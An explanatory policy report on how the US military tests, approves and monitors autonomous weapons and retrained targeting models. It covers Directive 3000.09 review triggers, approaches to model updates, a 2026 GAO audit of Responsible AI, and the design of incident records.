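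Earlier in the year, on February 9, border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a laser weapon borrowed from the Pentagon to shoot down metallic party balloons that they mistook for drug cartel drones. Nobody had coordinated the shooting with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport, according to The Cipher Brief. The laser apparently hit its targets, so testing its accuracy would not have prevented the mistake, but a rehearsed procedure for identifying objects and calling the aviation authorities might have.

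Singsit (2026) reports in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* that five federal departments agreed in November to coordinate more closely against drones, including a process for evaluating equipment before deployment. Outside scrutiny of the military's own effort had changed in June, when the inspector general shifted the focus of an evaluation from how the services carry out the task force's policy to whether counter-drone systems work together, according to the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation* (2026).

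### When speed is worth the risk

The moral argument for speed is strong. Small attack drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine, according to Pentagon testimony published by the Senate Armed Services Committee. A unit without a defense against them is already in danger, and it is reasonable to make reviewers acknowledge that asking for another month means choosing one risk over another.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the test could find. Suppose the army plans to fire 100 of the invented munitions a week for a year, and a three-week trial would reveal a fault that causes a wrong attack in 2 percent of flights. If engineers then fix the fault, the trial prevents about 104 wrong attacks, but units go without 300 munitions during those three weeks. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that such a fault exists, the expected number of wrong attacks prevented falls to about ten,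 which the army has to compare with the soldiers it might lose while waiting. The trial is probably still worthwhile for a new recognition model, but probably not for a stronger battery clip.

Supporters of fast buying also point out that cheap weapons can improve in use. This works well for faults that crews notice and care about, such as a drone losing its video or missing its target, but poorly when a munition destroys itself after losing its link and nobody sees that it hit a bus. Tests have to look for faults like this before fielding, because users can't report what they don't see.

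The history of slow procurement supports part of the case for speed. Years of testing revealed Patriot's misclassification problem but didn't lead to a full correction, and the Royal Air Force used an urgent purchase to add operator targeting to Brimstone after the ordinary process had missed it. These examples justify acting on evidence earlier, but they don't show that an army can do without it. Buyers who skipped the preparation often had problems later. The US Navy ordered frigates before finishing their design and then stopped work on them, and Maven's managers found that they couldn't hold suppliers to requirements they had never properly defined.

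The least damaging way to go faster is to limit how much depends on an unfinished test. The counter-drone directive allows interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk. An army could do the same with the munition that follows only a marked vehicle, by giving 200 to one unit for 60 days while trials in traffic continue. The version that searches for new targets would first need both senior reviews or a waiver. Either version's approval should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it with the new results. If the approval lasts until somebody objects, the trial can slip by a month, then by a year, while the army keeps ordering more.

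## Checking changes after the weapon is in service

An expiry date ensures that someone reviews a weapon again, but its software and use may change many times before then. Engineers may retrain the recognition model on new images, staff officers may add a vehicle to the target list, a commander may ship the munitions to another region, or a technician may unlock a function that the supplier had switched off. The munition looks the same after each change, but the test report, legal review and senior approval may no longer match what it does or where it is used.

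### Changes that need a new senior review

Paragraph 1.2.c(2) of the Department of Defense's directive lists five kinds of change that can leave an autonomous weapon no longer covered by its earlier approval. The table applies them to the hypothetical munition that searches for armored vehicles in open desert.

| What changes | Probably still covered | Probably needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Engineers correct an error in the search timer | New software predicts where a hidden vehicle will reappear |
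| Mission | Attacks on armored vehicles in a neighboring sector | Attacks on supply columns far behind the front |
| Surroundings | Another desert with similar traffic | Villages and busy roads |
| Targets | A new variant of a listed tank | Trucks |
| Enemy countermeasures | Stronger jamming of the same kind | Decoys, or captured vehicles of a listed type |

A new version of a weapon needs both senior reviews again only if it differs "substantially" from the approved one and the difference puts it outside the scope of what the officials approved. If the first approval covered "listed armored vehicles in open desert", adding trucks would clearly require new reviews. If it covered "ground vehicles", the army could argue that nothing has changed.

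The directive doesn't define "substantially" or name an official who decides what counts. As with the exemptions, the service that owns the weapon in practice judges its own changes. It may not have to record that judgment, because the directive calls for a written record when a service claims one of the four exemptions, but not when it finds that an earlier approval still covers a modified weapon. The senior officials could address this in the approval itself by naming who judges later changes and requiring a signed comparison with the approved version.

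A move to a new region is harder to classify because the weapon itself doesn't change. The paragraph covers "modified versions", so a literal reader could argue that an unchanged munition needs no new review when the army takes it from the desert to a region full of villages. Other parts of the directive still require commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval, and the service to watch for changes in surroundings that call for more tests. But neither rule clearly requires the three officials to review the weapon again.

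The paragraph also covers only weapons that have already passed senior review. The munition that follows a marked vehicle never needed that review, so engineers can retrain its tracker every week without notifying senior officials, unless an update makes it autonomous. Lower-level rules still protect against unsafe changes to this munition. The services must ensure legal review of modifications to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and any change after the initial operational tests must go through suitable testing to check that critical safety features still work.

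Those testing rules offer a way to spot a hidden change. A weapon's operating state is its status at a given moment, such as following, target lost, searching or aborting, and a state transition matrix shows which states it can move between. Suppose the munition could search only after an operator entered a code, and an update lets it go from "target lost" to "searching" without the operator. The update may be a single line of software and adds no new state, but a reviewer can find the change by comparing the old and new matrices. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole weapon. Comparing matrices won't reveal the effects of retraining, which changes what the munition identifies as an armored vehicle but leaves its states the same.

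### An invented example: six versions behind

Suppose the supplier retrains the munition's model every two weeks because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage, and a senior review takes 90 days. Both figures are invented.

The reviewers receive version 1 on day 0. The supplier finishes version 2 on day 14 and version 7 on day 84. When the approval arrives on day 90, version 1 is six versions behind. The army can issue version 1, which is three months old, or version 7, which no reviewer has examined. If the reviewers then start on version 7, crews will have to use version 1 until day 180.

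In a year, the supplier produces 26 versions and the reviewers finish about four reviews. Hiring more reviewers would let the department examine every version, but each approval would still arrive 90 days late. To keep up, the department has to shorten the review to less than two weeks or let some versions through without a review.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each retraining changes the software's answer on 1 percent of a fixed set of test pictures. No version looks substantially different from the one before it, yet after 26 rounds the answers could differ from the original software's on as many as 26 percent of the pictures. Under the directive, the baseline for a modified weapon is the one officials approved, so a service shouldn't compare each version only with its predecessor.

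### Freezing, pre-approving or retesting

The simplest solution is to freeze the model. Crews then use the same software that testers and lawyers examined, and an investigator knows which version was running. This suits a ship's defensive gun if the missiles it has to recognize change slowly.

Freezing the model works less well when the enemy adapts every few weeks, because a frozen model can become less accurate as conditions change. If ambulance crews start fitting steel cages against drones, the munition may begin to mistake ambulances for armored vehicles. Freezing also preserves faults that engineers already know how to fix. Units whose munitions keep missing may load unofficial software, and then nobody knows which version they are firing. The directive allows for change, since testers must show before fielding that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct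 unintended behavior.

Officials could instead approve a range of changes in advance. For the searching munition, the approval might read: "The supplier may retrain the model on new pictures of the listed vehicles. No version may mistake more than 1 percent of the ambulances in a sealed set of test pictures for armored vehicles. The target list, the 300-meter radius and the 30-second limit may not change." The directive doesn't mention such ranges, but it measures changes against the scope of the earlier approval, so officials could arguably define that scope to include a range of changes.

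Approving a range of changes in advance lets officials decide what is acceptable before anyone is in a hurry, and the supplier can then move quickly. But officials have to foresee what could go wrong. A new version might meet the limit for ambulances but start attacking school buses, which nobody had listed. Officials may also write the range too broadly. If it permits any "improvements to target recognition", they have in effect approved software that doesn't exist yet.

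Under the remaining method, a computer retests every version and people decide on the larger changes. The computer runs the new model overnight on the sealed pictures and through thousands of simulated attacks. If no result has worsened by more than a set margin, the version can go to units. Otherwise, a named official examines it. The directive already calls for automated testing tools "whenever feasible".

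This is the only method of the three that checks every version without stopping improvements. But an automated test will miss some faults, and it will miss more when updates are frequent. Suppose one version in ten has a dangerous fault and the test catches 90 percent of these versions. With 26 versions a year, about 2.6 would be faulty and the test would miss 0.26, or roughly one every four years. An army with 20 weapons on the same schedule would issue about five faulty versions a year.

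The sealed pictures also become less useful with time. A supplier who learns which versions passed can gradually adjust the model to suit pictures its engineers have never seen, so testers have to keep replacing some of the pictures. The human decision can also become less careful, because an official who has looked into many harmless warnings may only glance at the next one.

The safest arrangement for the searching munition combines all three methods. The army would freeze the target list, the limits and the state transitions, permit retraining within a written range, and test each version automatically. A fault that nobody listed or tested for could still get through, and the army would have to discover it by using the weapon.

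The U.S. Senate bill by Senators Coons and Reed would make each verification of an autonomous weapon expire after three years, when the department would have to review the weapon again. Many weapons now exempt under the directive would also need verification, unless they fit one of the bill's own exceptions. But a model retrained every two weeks would go through 78 versions before its verification expired. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified without defining the phrase, so it would leave open the same question as the directive.

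The senators would require an updated legal review before fielding, but would let the under secretary for research and engineering temporarily waive it for a weapon used in a real conflict. The waiver could last "longer than one year", and the text sets no maximum. Suppliers are also likely to change the software most often during wartime.

### The Pentagon's software pathway

The Pentagon has a separate acquisition pathway for software and requires programs that are mainly software to use it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the pathway's two phases. In the planning phase, a program team writes its strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting the software. In the execution phase, the team repeatedly codes, tests and delivers the software, starting with a basic version that users can try. The pathway has two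 branches, one for applications and one for software embedded in equipment, which could include the munition's recognition model.

This guidance suits frequent updates far better than a procedure built around one finished product. Lugo and Davis tested whether it also suits AI by taking two invented programs through the planning phase. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and the other was a flight planner that follows fixed rules. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

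| Concern | Guidance for the targeting AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate documents that a team may overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum content for records of where data came from or how people labeled it |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after delivery | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or a new authorization |
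| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed check before the execution phase that people can supervise and override the system |

The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from applying it to software that learns. The lack of triggers for action matters most once a weapon is in service. Teams can find instructions to monitor their AI, but no standard for how far its performance may fall before someone must act. Lugo and Davis warn that a team may therefore treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update.

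Without the release record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a munition hit the wrong vehicle because of a programming error, poor training data or deliberate tampering. Engineers might also not know which earlier software version they could safely restore.

Lugo and Davis propose adding a branch for AI to the pathway. Each program in that branch would have to define in advance what triggers retraining, a return to an earlier version, or a new authorization. For the munition, a trigger might be the share of civilian vehicles among the software's proposed targets doubling within a week.

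Their ratings are careful judgments about documents and don't measure how real programs perform. Only one of the two did the rating, because that author knew defense procurement much better. They also didn't examine the execution phase, when most updates happen. Their list of governing documents, drawn up in November 2025, leaves out Directive 3000.09, whose rules on retesting would apply to a weapon. But the directive has no numerical triggers either, so the gap they found probably exists for weapons too.

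Congress has ordered an assessment framework for AI models by June 2027. The framework could supply such triggers, but it may not, because Congress set no performance thresholds and left several key terms undefined, as Basumallik and colleagues point out.

### The October 2026 audit

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines whether Pentagon AI projects follow the department's own guidelines for "Responsible AI", its name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach grew out of ethical principles from 2020. In May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six broad tenets, and in 2022 the department drew up a plan with 64 lines of work to put them into practice.

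GAO auditors surveyed ten organizations about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's descriptions of the projects were current through March 2026.

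| Subject | Answers from the ten organizations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in their guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in their guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Project requirements that match the tenets | Four said there were none |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |

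The six teams that found risks aren't necessarily worse than the four that found none, since a team has to look for risks to find them. The three teams that didn't know whether anyone would monitor their weapons are more worrying, because an autonomous weapon can't pass its second senior review without monitoring in place. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Those teams may still have had time to decide.

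GAO cautions that the ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The organizations also supplied the answers themselves, and gave most of the answers before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made speed the priority.

Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps reported that the tools for following the guidelines weren't available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A weapons team with both problems could not inspect its model or use the department's tools to assess it.

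The groups meant to help lacked staff and regular meetings. The council that coordinates Responsible AI didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to competing work. During that time, four organizations had problems that they thought collaboration could have helped with. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO as warning that the council "is at risk of lapsing again" because it still has no charter. The division that runs the program had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest while it was being reorganized.

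Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, though the department has signaled that its staff should follow them. The duty is firmer for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires their AI to be consistent with both the ethical principles and the 2022 plan. However, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were incomplete in April 2026, so a senior official who has to verify that a weapon follows the plan must first work out what the unfinished parts require.

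The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also shifted. According to GAO, the January strategy clarified that Responsible AI should use models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. A team could therefore satisfy this part of the policy by removing a restriction that the supplier added because the model was unreliable.

GAO made two recommendations to the defense secretary:

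- The chief digital and AI officer should give the council a charter that defines its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule.
- The same officer should address the Responsible AI division's staffing needs.

The department agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by October 22. It didn't answer NPR's question about when it would. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration. In an earlier recommendation, GAO asked for a timeline for fully defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed and in August 2024 sent a plan to finish coding the relevant jobs by September 2026, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

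The two new recommendations would strengthen the offices that advise weapons teams, but neither would require a team to test a retrained model or tell anyone that the model had changed. A full staff and regular meetings could help teams agree on what should trigger a test or a notice, though someone would still have to make those triggers binding.

### What auditors and incident records can add

An approver reviews one weapon at one time, relying mostly on evidence from the service that wants it. Auditors can compare projects and return later to check whether people kept their promises. For example, the officials who approve the munition may see a convincing plan to monitor it. A year later, an auditor can ask who has been reading the data and what they did in response. Auditors can also notice that several teams have the same problem, such as a supplier that won't explain its model, when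 each team may think it is the only one affected.

But audits are slow, and GAO can't stop a weapon. The audit of Responsible AI ran from September 2024 to October 2026, long enough for a model retrained every two weeks to go through more than 50 versions. An army needs its own records from the field to catch a dangerous version while crews are still using it.

A useful incident record for the munition would include the software version, the place and time, the operator's commands, the state of the link, and what the munition hit. It would also count near misses and uneventful flights, because four wrong attacks would be much more alarming in 100 flights than in 4,000. The version number matters just as much as the number of flights.

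| Software | Flights | Wrong attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Version 13 | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| Both together | 550 | 8 | About 1.5% |

An army that recorded only the totals might accept a rate of 1.5 percent and miss that the latest update had made wrong attacks about eight times more frequent. If the true rate were still 0.5 percent, the chance of six or more wrong attacks in 150 flights would be less than 1 in 5,000. With the version numbers, the army would have good reason to return to version 12 that day.

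Frequent updates make such patterns harder to see. If the army fires 100 munitions a week and replaces the software every two weeks, each version makes only 200 flights. A version that attacks the wrong object 1 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of making 200 flights without a wrong attack. Investigators should also compare groups of versions that share training data, since a fault may persist from one version to the next.

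Under the directive, the director of operational test and evaluation sets the standards for collecting data after fielding, so the proposed cuts to that office could also weaken the records. The Senate committee's defense bill includes a repository of failures and near misses, which would help, especially if its staff were independent of the program they were recording. Without such records, near misses can remain anecdotes, as Patriot's did in 1991.

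Crews also need to know that an honest report won't count against them, because the army may learn of a near miss only if the operator chooses to report it. Someone must then have the authority to act on that report. The army could give one officer the power to withdraw a software version from every unit at once, and require that officer to decide whether to withdraw it within a day of any report of a mistaken attack.
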